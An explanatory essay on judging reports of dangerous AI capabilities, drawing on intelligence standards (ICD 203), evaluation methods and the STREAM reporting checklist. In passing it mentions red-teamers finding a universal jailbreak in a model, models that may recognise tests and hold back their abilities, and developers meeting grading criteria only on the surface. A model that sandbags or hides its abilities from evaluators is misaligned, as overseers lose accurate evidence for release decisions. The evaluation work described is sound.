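# Quality standards for reports on dangerous AI capabilities

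## What evaluation reports are and who uses them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers run these tests on a new model before they release it, and government institutes and outside organisations run some too. The testers write up their results for people who have to decide whether to release the model and with which restrictions, whether to buy it, or whether to intervene. Those people rarely saw the tests, so they rely almost entirely on the written report.

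CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts a model's skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Doing well in a hard science exam is not enough to show this. A model may explain uranium enrichment perfectly well, but it cannot supply centrifuges, so the explanation is almost useless to a private person. A state that already has reactors and engineers might gain more from it. A useful test therefore has to take into account who is asking and what they already have.

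### The main kinds of test

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods that most evaluators still use. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote it before taking its present name in February 2025.

The cheapest type of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview by an association of AI developers, lists the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy as a common example. Its questions cover knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that a malicious person might want. A second AI model often marks the answers using a rubric that experts wrote, and the evaluators check its marks against human ones. The process takes only days, but the AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

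In an agent task, the model gets tools and works through many steps by itself. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and estimated that it would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete it, according to the Transformer newsletter article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Many such tasks involve a "flag", a piece of text hidden on the target computer. A model that produces the flag must have got in, so these tasks are easy to score.

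In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to produce something harmful. The institute's red-teamers needed six hours to find a way of prompting GPT-5.5 that gets past its protections across many kinds of request (a universal jailbreak). People notice things that a marking scheme would miss, but they are slow, and the institute says that its red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

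The most direct evidence on misuse comes from a controlled trial of human uplift. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with existing tools such as internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. CSIS describes two trials in biology. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean about 54% in the model group.) In the other trial, 153 people did real laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on finishing a multi-stage procedure. Both results can be right, since someone who can write a protocol may still be unable to carry it out. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones might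 do better.

### One invented test, from question to score

Suppose a developer worries about someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience who wants to grow a known virus. This worry is the start of a *threat model*, a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what route, and what the AI model would add. Virologists tell the developer that such people mostly fail because their experiments go wrong and they can't work out why, so the developer decides to test the model's troubleshooting skill. Practising on a dangerous virus would be reckless, so the team writes 100 questions about failed experiments with a harmless one. The team then needs to argue in its report that skill with the harmless virus carries over to the dangerous one.

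If twenty working virologists answer the same questions as a model and get 45 right on average, that score is the *baseline*, the result of a comparison group on the same test. The baseline depends on choices that seem minor, such as whether the virologists had internet access, how long they had, and whether they were paid to try hard. A bored panel scores lower, which makes the model look stronger by comparison.

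The model answers 38 of the 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and it declines to answer the other 22. Its score of 38% is lower than the virologists' score. But the refusals come from its *safeguards*, which are measures such as refusal training and content filters that limit what a deployed model will do. The refusals don't show whether the model knows the answers. On the 78 questions it answered, it scored 49%, which is higher than the virologists' score.

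The team also hasn't yet tried very hard to bring out the most the model can do. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) and computing time that evaluators use to do this. The team takes a copy of the model without refusal training and gives it web search. They try different prompts on separate practice questions, because tuning the prompts on the real questions would inflate the score. On the real test, this copy gets 61 questions right.

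The developer's policy sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Here the threshold is troubleshooting as well as a working virologist. A score of 38% puts the model below the threshold and 61% puts it well above, although the underlying model and the questions are the same. The published report gives only the model's score of 61% and the expert baseline of 45%. Had the team stopped early, the report would have given 38%, and that figure would have looked just as reliable. The STREAM checklist, which sets out what a report should disclose about its tests, is meant to get details like these reported.

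Even when a score is well described, a developer needs an argument to connect it to a decision about release. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three common arguments. The developer can compare the new model with an older one that it already judged safe enough. It can argue that some bottleneck, such as hands-on laboratory skill, would still stop an attacker who had the model. Or it can have people act out a large part of the attack in a safe form, with and without the model, and measure how much further they get with it. Comparison with an older model is quick, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one.

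### Four documents

Most readers encounter evaluation reports in the form of a *model report*, in which a developer describes one model's tests and safeguards. Companies call it a system card or model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, begins with the tests that Anthropic runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which capabilities require which protections. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making existing weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its stated reason is that the model differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still has several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. To check this argument from comparison, a reader needs Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three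 weeks earlier.

The rest of the card mixes measurements, conclusions and decisions about release, sometimes in the same paragraph. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research staff, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development attributable to AI. It reports that Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card, but sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. For now, it has set the model's filters with a wider margin against jailbreaks. The card also reports results on child safety, elections and political even-handedness. When tested as an agent with the production safeguards off, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests less often than any other.

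The card mostly refers readers elsewhere on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Anthropic calls this risk low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". That is a *wider risk report*, which covers the danger from a company's models taken together, including some that it hasn't released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a long argument. For misalignment, it presents a threat model, then eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One of the limitations is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

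An *outside evaluator's own report* describes tests that someone other than the developer ran. METR, a nonprofit that studies how capable AI models are at long tasks, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave it five tasks. METR (2026) set out to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic printed METR's summary in the system card, and in its own executive summary it cited external testing as consistent with its verdict on AI research. That citation doesn't contradict METR's caveats, but a hurried reader could mistake it for an endorsement that METR did not give.

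In an *external review*, an outsider critiques a report that the developer wrote. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version. It reviewed the text of 11 February and then a revision it received on 3 March, and explained in an appendix how the two reviews differ. A reviewer can find a gap in the reasoning or a claim that the evidence doesn't support. But the evidence still comes mainly from the developer, and a favourable review does not mean that anyone repeated the tests.

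### Who reads them, and what they decide

Company executives decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), one team at Anthropic evaluates the capabilities, another reviews and criticises the findings, the material goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive decides. A company's board has to judge whether the executives followed the company's policy and whether the policy is still good enough.

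Regulators use the reports to decide whether a company has kept its promises and met any legal duties to report, and whether to investigate. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, use them to decide what to test more closely and what to tell their governments, but they do not decide whether a model is released. The publication Transformer criticized this in the case of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the universal jailbreak, but the British institute could not properly verify the final configuration, and the model was released with only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

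Customers use evaluation reports to decide whether to buy a model and how much to let it do. They care more about what the released version blocks than about what an unrestricted copy could do. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, and laboratories whose research triggers the biology safeguards can apply for verified access. A firm that wants the model to work unattended on the firm's code should probably read the agent test results first.

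The public, including journalists and independent researchers, has to decide how far to trust the companies and what rules to ask for. Many people will read only the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design as external testers, but readers need a second document to learn that METR's work was about the speed of AI research.

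### Why readers have to take so much on trust

Very few of these readers can rerun the tests. Evaluators keep many questions secret because published questions end up in training data and some of them would help an attacker. Developers give copies of a model without safeguards only to people they choose.

The testing is also hurried. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The AI Security Institute allows several weeks for its deepest level of testing, which can include uplift trials that take longer than four days.

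A developer that writes a model report usually wants to release the model. Outside evaluators have less at stake in the results, but they need the developer's permission for access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Some terms have since loosened. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. SecureBio, which is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator, still needs the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

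Readers of an evaluation report may not see the evidence that the evaluator saw. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it) and that the use of AI explained roughly 80% of the acceleration. By simple arithmetic, AI alone would then account for a pace about 1.8 times the old one, just under the doubling that Anthropic had said in September it did not see. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to thezvi's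 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor" and that evaluation results are still among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. He is probably right on both counts. Readers of intelligence assessments have long been in a similar position, since they can't question the informant or see the intercept. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets rules for the US analysts who write for them.

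## Judging a report by its method rather than its outcome

Under an *outcome standard*, a report is good if its conclusion proves right. A *process standard* is a rule about how to conduct and write up an analysis, and readers can check whether a report meets it before anyone knows if the conclusion is right.

Judging a report by its method can lead to a different verdict from judging it by its outcome. Suppose the developer in the invented virology test had stopped at its first score of 38%, declared the model below the threshold and released it, and nobody ever misused it. The report would look fine in hindsight, but it would still be a bad report because the developer got a reassuring answer by not trying very hard. A careful team can also have good reasons to call an event unlikely and then see it occur.

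ICD 203 consists almost entirely of process standards.

### Where ICD 203 came from

American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002 they misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment for the government. Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, the act's section on analysis and now part of the U.S. Code, gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to put someone in charge of the quality of finished reports. That person may not help produce any individual report.

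The law also contained a short checklist, which Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) quote in full in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). It covers the quality of sources, the expression of uncertainty, the distinction between information and the analyst's own assumptions, and alternative analyses. These became the first four of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. Thomas Fingar, the office's first head of analysis, supervised the drafting of the directive, which appeared in June 2007.

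James Clapper, as Director, signed the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, on 2 January 2015. One later technical amendment gave more independence to the analytic ombuds, an official to whom analysts can bring complaints about bias or political pressure. Another required the heads of agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. Congress had ordered that training in December 2022, in a provision that lapses after five years. In December 2025, Congress dropped a separate requirement for annual briefings on the review of finished reports, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

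The directive sets standards for both writing and grading reports. Every agency must run a programme that evaluates its own reports against these standards, and ODNI runs one across all of them. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, notes that ODNI collects and shares good practice from this grading, but the agencies do not systematically share what they learn from their own use of the standards.

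### The standards, applied to an AI report

The directive has five main standards, and the fifth contains the nine on tradecraft, meaning the analyst's working methods.

Analysts must be objective, which includes knowing their own assumptions and being willing to revise earlier judgements when the facts change. A developer that calls a new model safe because it resembles an old one would have to check that its judgement of the old one still holds. Analysts must also work independently of political considerations. The closest equivalent for a developer is commercial pressure, so a planned launch date must not shape the findings. Analysis must be timely, and an AI report that arrives after the release decision is too late for its main use. Analysts must also draw on all available sources and address critical gaps. An AI developer would therefore have to include the tests that went badly, the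 results of outside evaluators and a plain list of the dangerous abilities that nobody tested.

Some of these standards conflict. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, which made its assessment timely but narrow. ICD 203 allows for this by requiring analysts to apply the standards in a way that suits a report's purpose, sources, timetable and readers. A report on a four-day test can still be good if the evaluator claims only what four days of work can support.

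The nine tradecraft standards are more specific:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods. A developer would explain who wrote the questions, how the testers brought out the model's best performance, and why the baseline group makes a fair comparison.
2. Express and explain uncertainty. A developer would state how likely the harm is, separately state how much confidence it has in its evidence, and name the causes of its doubt.
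3. Distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. In the virology example, 61 correct answers are information. It is an assumption that skill with a harmless virus carries over to a dangerous one, and it is a judgement that the model has reached the threshold.
4. Analyse alternatives. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that it recognised the test and held back. The developer would assess each plausible explanation.
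5. Show relevance to the customer and address implications. The developer would explain what a result means for release, access and safeguards. A benchmark score without a threat model fails here.
6. Argue clearly and logically. The main message comes first, evidence supports it, and significant contrary evidence appears too. An executive summary that is more reassuring than the chapter behind it would fail.
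7. Explain change or consistency. If the verdict differs from the one on the previous model, the developer would explain whether the model, the test or the reasoning changed. Analysts must also bring significant disagreements between agencies to the reader's attention. In AI, the dispute between METR and Anthropic over the pace of research would qualify.
8. Make accurate judgements. Analysts must not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and they must be precise about what will happen, when and how probably. Anthropic's "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities is hard to prove wrong. If Anthropic had written that the model cannot complete a particular attack within a particular budget, another tester could check.
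9. Use visual information where it helps. A single chart could show the new model, its predecessor and the human baseline on one scale, with the margin of error for each.

ODNI does not grade the eighth standard, accuracy, by outcome, although it looks like an outcome standard. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes the official rating scale, in which graders mark most standards from "poor" to "excellent" but mark accuracy as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". Going by those labels, an analyst could get full marks for a clear and unhedged judgement that turns out to be false. This is probably unavoidable, since the graders usually don't know the truth either when a report comes in.

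ICD 203 has been applied to AI once before. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned its nine standards into a checklist on which a user rates an AI system from 0 to 3. Their example is a tool that sorts an intelligence analyst's incoming material into topics and summarises each one. The tool scores well on distinguishing information from judgement if it links every summary to its source documents, but badly on alternatives if it offers only one set of topics when the data are noisy. The paper's three use cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the scorecard without testing it.

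That scorecard rates AI systems and their outputs, not reports about the systems. A chatbot that cites its sources perfectly would score well even if its developer had published a useless report on whether the chatbot can help build a weapon.

### The argument for grading the method

The argument for applying process standards to AI reports has four premises:

1. The catastrophes at issue are rare, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a report was right.
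2. Evidence about the outcome arrives long after people have to decide.
3. People add safeguards because of the report, and the safeguards change the outcome.
4. Good method tends to produce better judgements.

If all four hold, people who have to act on a report now should grade how its writers worked.

When catastrophes are rare, a year without one is weak evidence about which risk estimate is right. Suppose one report puts the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe at 1% a year, and a rival report puts it at 0.01%. A year without such a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the first report is right and 99.99% if the second is, so it favours the second by a factor of only 1.01. It would take about 230 such years to favour the second report by ten to one. Counting many models together would speed this up if their risks were independent, but models from one developer share training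 methods and safeguards, so their risks are not independent. An actual catastrophe would favour the first report by a hundred to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

Delay makes it even harder to judge a report by its outcome. Someone who set out to grow a virus with a model's help might need months or years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. Anthropic, for example, published the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Investigators would also have to find out which model the person used, if any. Hacking gives faster feedback, so this is less of a problem for reports on hacking.

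Safeguards also make outcomes harder to interpret. If a developer finds that a model is dangerous and restricts it, and no attack follows, the restrictions may have worked or the model may never have been as dangerous as the developer thought. Intelligence analysts face the same problem, since a warning that leads a government to reinforce its border may prevent the invasion it predicted. Safeguards hide whether a forecast of harm was right, but a second team can still check a claim about the model's ability by repeating the test on a copy without the safeguards, which the developer can provide.

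So outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reports on the worst harms, but it doesn't follow that method is a good one. Someone could accept the points about rarity, delay and safeguards and still think that reports that follow ICD 203 are tidier but wrong just as often. The case for judging reports by their method therefore depends on the fourth premise.

### Do good methods produce better judgements?

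Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman break the premise into three assumptions: different people can apply the standards consistently, high scores correlate with good reasoning, and good reasoning correlates with accurate judgement. They tested the first two.

The reports dealt with invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students spent about half an hour reading a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale and then graded 27 reports, with three graders to a report. The intraclass correlation measures their agreement by comparing the spread of grades for the same report with the spread of all grades. It was 0.294, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

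For the second experiment, the researchers picked the 13 reports that had caused the most disagreement and recruited 36 new students. This time, small groups first spent 45 minutes agreeing on a grade for a practice report. Agreement on the ten reports that had three graders rose to 0.612, which counts as good. The typical gap between two graders' totals fell from 5.4 points to 4.1, on a scale that runs to 24.

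These numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.33 to 0.65 in the first experiment and from −0.10 to 0.89 in the second, so the two overlap heavily and both include zero. The practice session probably helped, but the study is too small to establish how much. The graders also still disagreed widely on some of the most important criteria: how well a report describes its sources, how accurate its judgements are and how clear its logic is.

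*Better Together*, a larger study, gives a firmer answer. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays had two hours of training, then each graded the same 64 reports over four days.

| Graders whose scores are averaged | Agreement (1 = complete) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

One person's grade is unreliable even after training, but the average of three people's grades is tolerably reliable. ODNI uses a similar process, in which two evaluators grade each report and discuss it before a third checks their work. Dropping the standard on visual information improved the reliability of three graders' average about as much as doubling the number of graders, because graders could hardly agree on what the standard required.

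AI model reports should therefore be graded by at least three people who have practised together. Even that may not be enough, because the reports in these studies were answers to self-contained puzzles, whereas a system card covers dozens of tests in several sciences and leaves out much of the evidence. But professional graders might do better than students. Marcoci and colleagues mention both possibilities and do not claim to know which effect is larger.

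The second assumption, that high scores go with good reasoning, has some support. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers compared the students' grades with ratings by experts who knew the problems in detail. The correlation was 0.29 without the practice session and 0.61 with it. But the experts belonged to the team developing the platform used to write the reports. The result has some value, but it compares opinions with opinions, and shows only that the rating scale brings novices closer to the views of one group of experienced readers.

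These studies did not test whether reports with better grades are more often right. Marcoci and colleagues explicitly leave that for later work. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who wrote that the intelligence agencies had placed a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the process standards will be more accurate.

The agencies' confidence in their standards doesn't show that following them makes reports more accurate. Fingar said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed that they were getting better, but if the data are grades on the standards, they show only that analysts were getting better at meeting the standards. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 intelligence professionals. They strongly endorsed all of the ICD 203 standards and thought that their organisations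 complied well, and they were keener on the aims of intelligence work than on the means. Their answers help predict whether analysts will put up with the rules, but they aren't evidence that the rules work.

Some evidence also points the other way. The directive tells analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, take this to mean the agencies' "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step routines for thinking through a problem. They argue that the agencies adopted these because respected insiders thought them sensible, and that almost nobody checked whether they work. A review by Stephen Coulthart, which Marcoci and colleagues summarise, found credible studies of only three of twelve core techniques, and only one of the three had consistently proved effective.

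One technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, may even do harm. An analyst lists several explanations and the available evidence, then marks how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. Mandel and Tetlock cite an experiment in which analysts who were trained in this method and told to use it gave less coherent probability estimates than untrained colleagues from the same cohort. Their estimates shifted more when a possibility was broken down into its parts. When a supporter proposed testing the technique in 2010, its inventor, Richards Heuer, replied that he would rather rely on common sense than on a test that did not exactly match how agencies use it.

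The experiment tested a routine for thinking, whereas most of the nine standards in ICD 203 concern what the analyst tells the reader. Its result therefore doesn't show that practices such as disclosing sources are a bad idea. But it undermines the argument that the standards must help because they are obviously sensible, since the competing-hypotheses method also looked obviously sensible.

It is also unclear whether better analysis would have prevented the failures that led to the directive. Marcoci and colleagues recount the case of Curve Ball, the informant who was the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The one American intelligence official who had met him told the CIA that he doubted the man's credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say",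 so a note on source quality existed but made no difference. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failure, concluded long before ICD 203 that the people who read the reports usually make the most crucial mistakes, and that changing the analysis can bring only marginal improvement.

On this evidence, it is plausible that good methods produce accurate judgements, but nobody has confirmed this for these standards. Complying with all of them would not show that an AI developer's conclusion was right.

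There is a weaker argument for process standards, though, which is that they can help readers find errors even if they never stop writers from making them. If the developer in the virology example states its assumption that skill with the harmless virus carries over, a virologist who knows better can object before the model's release, which she couldn't do if the assumption were hidden. This argument holds even if a report's grade is unrelated to its accuracy, but it requires competent readers who are free to object and a decision-maker who listens. In the Curve Ball case, the decision-maker didn't listen.

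### Compliance on the surface

A more practical worry is that developers will learn to satisfy the criteria without writing good reports. The graders in *Better Together* complained of this problem after they finished grading. One said that the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer did it badly. Another noticed that a report could score very well for a clear analytic message while failing to answer the question. A third pointed out that a writer who gave a probability without explanation got a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks.

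A developer that publishes a detailed argument gives critics more to find fault with than one that publishes a single confident sentence. If graders of AI reports punish every visible flaw, they give developers a reason to disclose less.

Adding up the marks also lets a report make up for bad logic with good charts. The 2018 experiments included an alternative that prevents this, in which a report had to reach a minimum on every standard to earn a given overall grade, with stricter minimums for evidence and reasoning. But this made the graders less consistent. Agreement was effectively zero without practice, and among three graders who had practised it was 0.491, compared with 0.612 for simple addition.

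The best reply to this objection is that ICD 203 already requires more than headings. Analysts must explain how a judgement would change if an assumption turned out to be false, and must avoid boilerplate when they explain a change of view. A grader can check a report's limitations in the same way. If a developer writes that "models may behave differently in deployment" without saying which conclusions this weakens and by how much, the sentence could appear in any report about any model and should get no credit. This check takes more expertise than looking for a section called "Limitations", and graders will disagree about it more often. The objection therefore still holds in part, because the standards that are easiest to grade consistently can also be met most easily without doing the analysis.

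People also adapt to being graded in ways that are harder to see. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, where they answer for whether it was right. Analysts who answer for outcomes may be blamed or praised for luck, while those who answer for process may start writing for the grader. Drawing on research into how people cope with such demands, Mandel and Tetlock worry that constant warnings against overconfidence push analysts into underconfidence. They cite studies in which strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident, so readers got vaguer advice than the analysts' knowledge could have supported. A developer whose reviewers reward caution could likewise hedge until the report no longer helps anyone to decide.

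### Some forecasts can be scored

The argument from rarity and delay applies to catastrophes, but much of what AI evaluators predict is neither rare nor slow to resolve. They could forecast how the next model will score on a hacking test, whether outside red-teamers will break the safeguards within a week, or whether novices with the model will beat novices without it in a laboratory trial. Anyone can check such forecasts against the results within weeks or months, so there is no need to treat good method as a substitute for being right.

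The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer had given an 80% chance that expert red-teamers would need more than a day to find a universal jailbreak in its model. If they found one in six hours, as the AI Security Institute's team did with GPT-5.5, the developer would score 0.8² = 0.64, while someone who had no idea and said 50% would score 0.25.

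One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and a handful are only slightly better. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent predictions at 80% confidence will get 16 right on average, but anything from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable. Developers would need to publish many forecasts before readers could tell skill from luck.

Intelligence agencies long resisted measuring the accuracy of their estimates. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, thought it was almost impossible. Others object that every question is unique, or that a probability can never be simply right or wrong. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser have argued that these difficulties can be overcome at least in part, and Marcoci and colleagues find their argument convincing. Mandel and Tetlock want the agencies to monitor accuracy systematically, partly because the results can be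 surprising. In one study they cite, cancer researchers with expertise in a topic were no better than others at predicting which trial results would replicate, but researchers whose publications had more impact made better predictions. It would be useful to know whether virologists are better than other people at forecasting how much an AI model will help a novice in a laboratory.

Keeping score also makes it possible to correct forecasts in ways that a writing standard can't. If a team's forecasts are consistently underconfident, they can be adjusted afterwards. Averaging several people's estimates cancels out some of their individual errors. In the experiment where the competing-hypotheses method did badly, the analysts' accuracy improved substantially after the researchers made each person's probabilities consistent and then averaged them.

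*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) treats forecasting as an addition to the existing ICD 203 standards, not a replacement for them. The two are compatible, since the eighth tradecraft standard already requires judgements precise enough for someone to check later.

A team with a good record on short-term forecasts, such as benchmark scores, could still be hopeless at judging whether a terrorist group would be able to use the model, because that depends on people and laboratories the team never observes. Readers still have to examine the method behind that judgement. But a developer that repeatedly underestimates its own models on tests it can check within a month should get less trust on questions it can't check at all. Readers can only see such a record if the developer publishes each forecast before the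 result comes in and describes the test closely enough that others can agree on what happened.

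## How fully a report describes its tests

Most claims in an evaluation report, not only forecasts, are hard to check without a detailed description of the test. *Completeness of reporting* is how fully a report gives the facts an outsider needs to understand, criticise and, where possible, repeat a test. The first tradecraft standard in ICD 203, on describing sources, data and methods, is similar.

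How completely a report describes a test is separate from the safety of the model and from the quality of the test, which depends on whether it measures the ability that matters and measures it well. A developer could describe 100 questions about the history of virology in full detail without showing whether the model can rescue a failed experiment. Another developer could run an excellent test but publish only a single number from it.

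### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for completeness that can also be used to score reports. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version is for question benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons.

Three of the eight authors each extended an older checklist by Luca Righetti, also an author, and the group merged the drafts. They then got comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tried a near-final version on two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

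The 28 criteria fall into six groups. Three cover the threat: which harm the test relates to, which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what a typical question looks like. Nine cover how the evaluators built and marked the test. Three cover elicitation, three cover the model's results, and five cover the baseline. The last five cover how the developer got from results to conclusions, including how long the safety team had to think before the release and whether anyone disagreed.

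Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A test that people mark needs different details from one that an AI model marks, and a developer without a human baseline must explain why it has none instead of describing one.

Each criterion has a "minimum" level and a "full credit" level. A report scores 0.5 on a criterion if it contains everything in the minimum, and 1 if it also contains all or most of the full-credit details. Otherwise it scores 0. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information only if it scores 1 on every criterion. They include the 0.5 score because some information is better than none.

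The information has to be in the report itself. If expert scores appear in a benchmark's original paper but not in the developer's report, the developer gets no credit for them. Details that would be dangerous to publish can be left out if an independent body has seen them and confirms this in the report.

STREAM's criteria are specific, to make empty compliance harder. For example, STREAM asks who wrote the answer key, what their qualifications were and whether anyone else checked it. If it only asked whether a report "describes how the test was developed", a developer could comply with one vague sentence. This specificity partly addresses a complaint from the people who graded intelligence reports under ICD 203, who said their scale rewarded reports for having headings.

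Version 1 does not cover red-teaming or trials of human uplift. McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly easy to extend to computer security, but uplift trials raise questions that benchmarks don't, such as how closely the participants resemble the people in the threat model. The group interviewed researchers who had run uplift trials, but offers only provisional advice that researchers disclose as much as they safely can about how they chose and designed the task. For other details, it refers them to CONSORT, the medical guidelines for reporting clinical trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers uplift trials separately.

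### A scored example

Suppose the developer in the invented virology example publishes this summary of its test:

> This test concerns someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience who wants to grow a known virus. We measured whether the model can work out why experiments fail, because virologists told us that such people usually get stuck there. The 100 short-answer questions are about a harmless virus, so the results may not fully apply to a dangerous one. An AI model marked the answers. We tested a copy of our model without refusal training, and gave it web search but no other software. We chose the prompts using separate practice questions and took one answer to each test question. The copy scored 61%. Twenty virologists, each with at least five years of laboratory work, averaged 45%. Our safety team had nine days to consider the results before release.

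Here is how the summary does on one criterion from each group.

| Group | What the criterion asks for | What the summary gives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The threat model, the ability tested, why the test suits it, and any major limitations | All of it | 1 |
| Building and marking | Whether anyone checked the marking model against human experts or another model | Nothing | 0 |
| Elicitation | How the team prompted the model, took its answers and equipped it; for full credit, also details such as sample prompts and time limits | The minimum | 0.5 |
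| Results | Results under other important conditions, such as with safeguards on, or a statement that nobody tested these | Nothing | 0 |
| Baseline | How many people took part and their qualifications; for full credit, also how the team recruited them | The minimum | 0.5 |
| Interpretation | How long the safety team had before release, with a rough figure for full credit | Nine days | 1 |

The summary gets 3 out of 6. It reads well, and a busy executive might not notice that anything was missing.

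The summary leaves out the ordinary model's score of 38% with its safeguards on, and a reader can't tell that it's missing. But someone who assesses the summary with STREAM will notice that the developer neither gives results for other conditions nor says that it tested no others, and can ask the developer about this.

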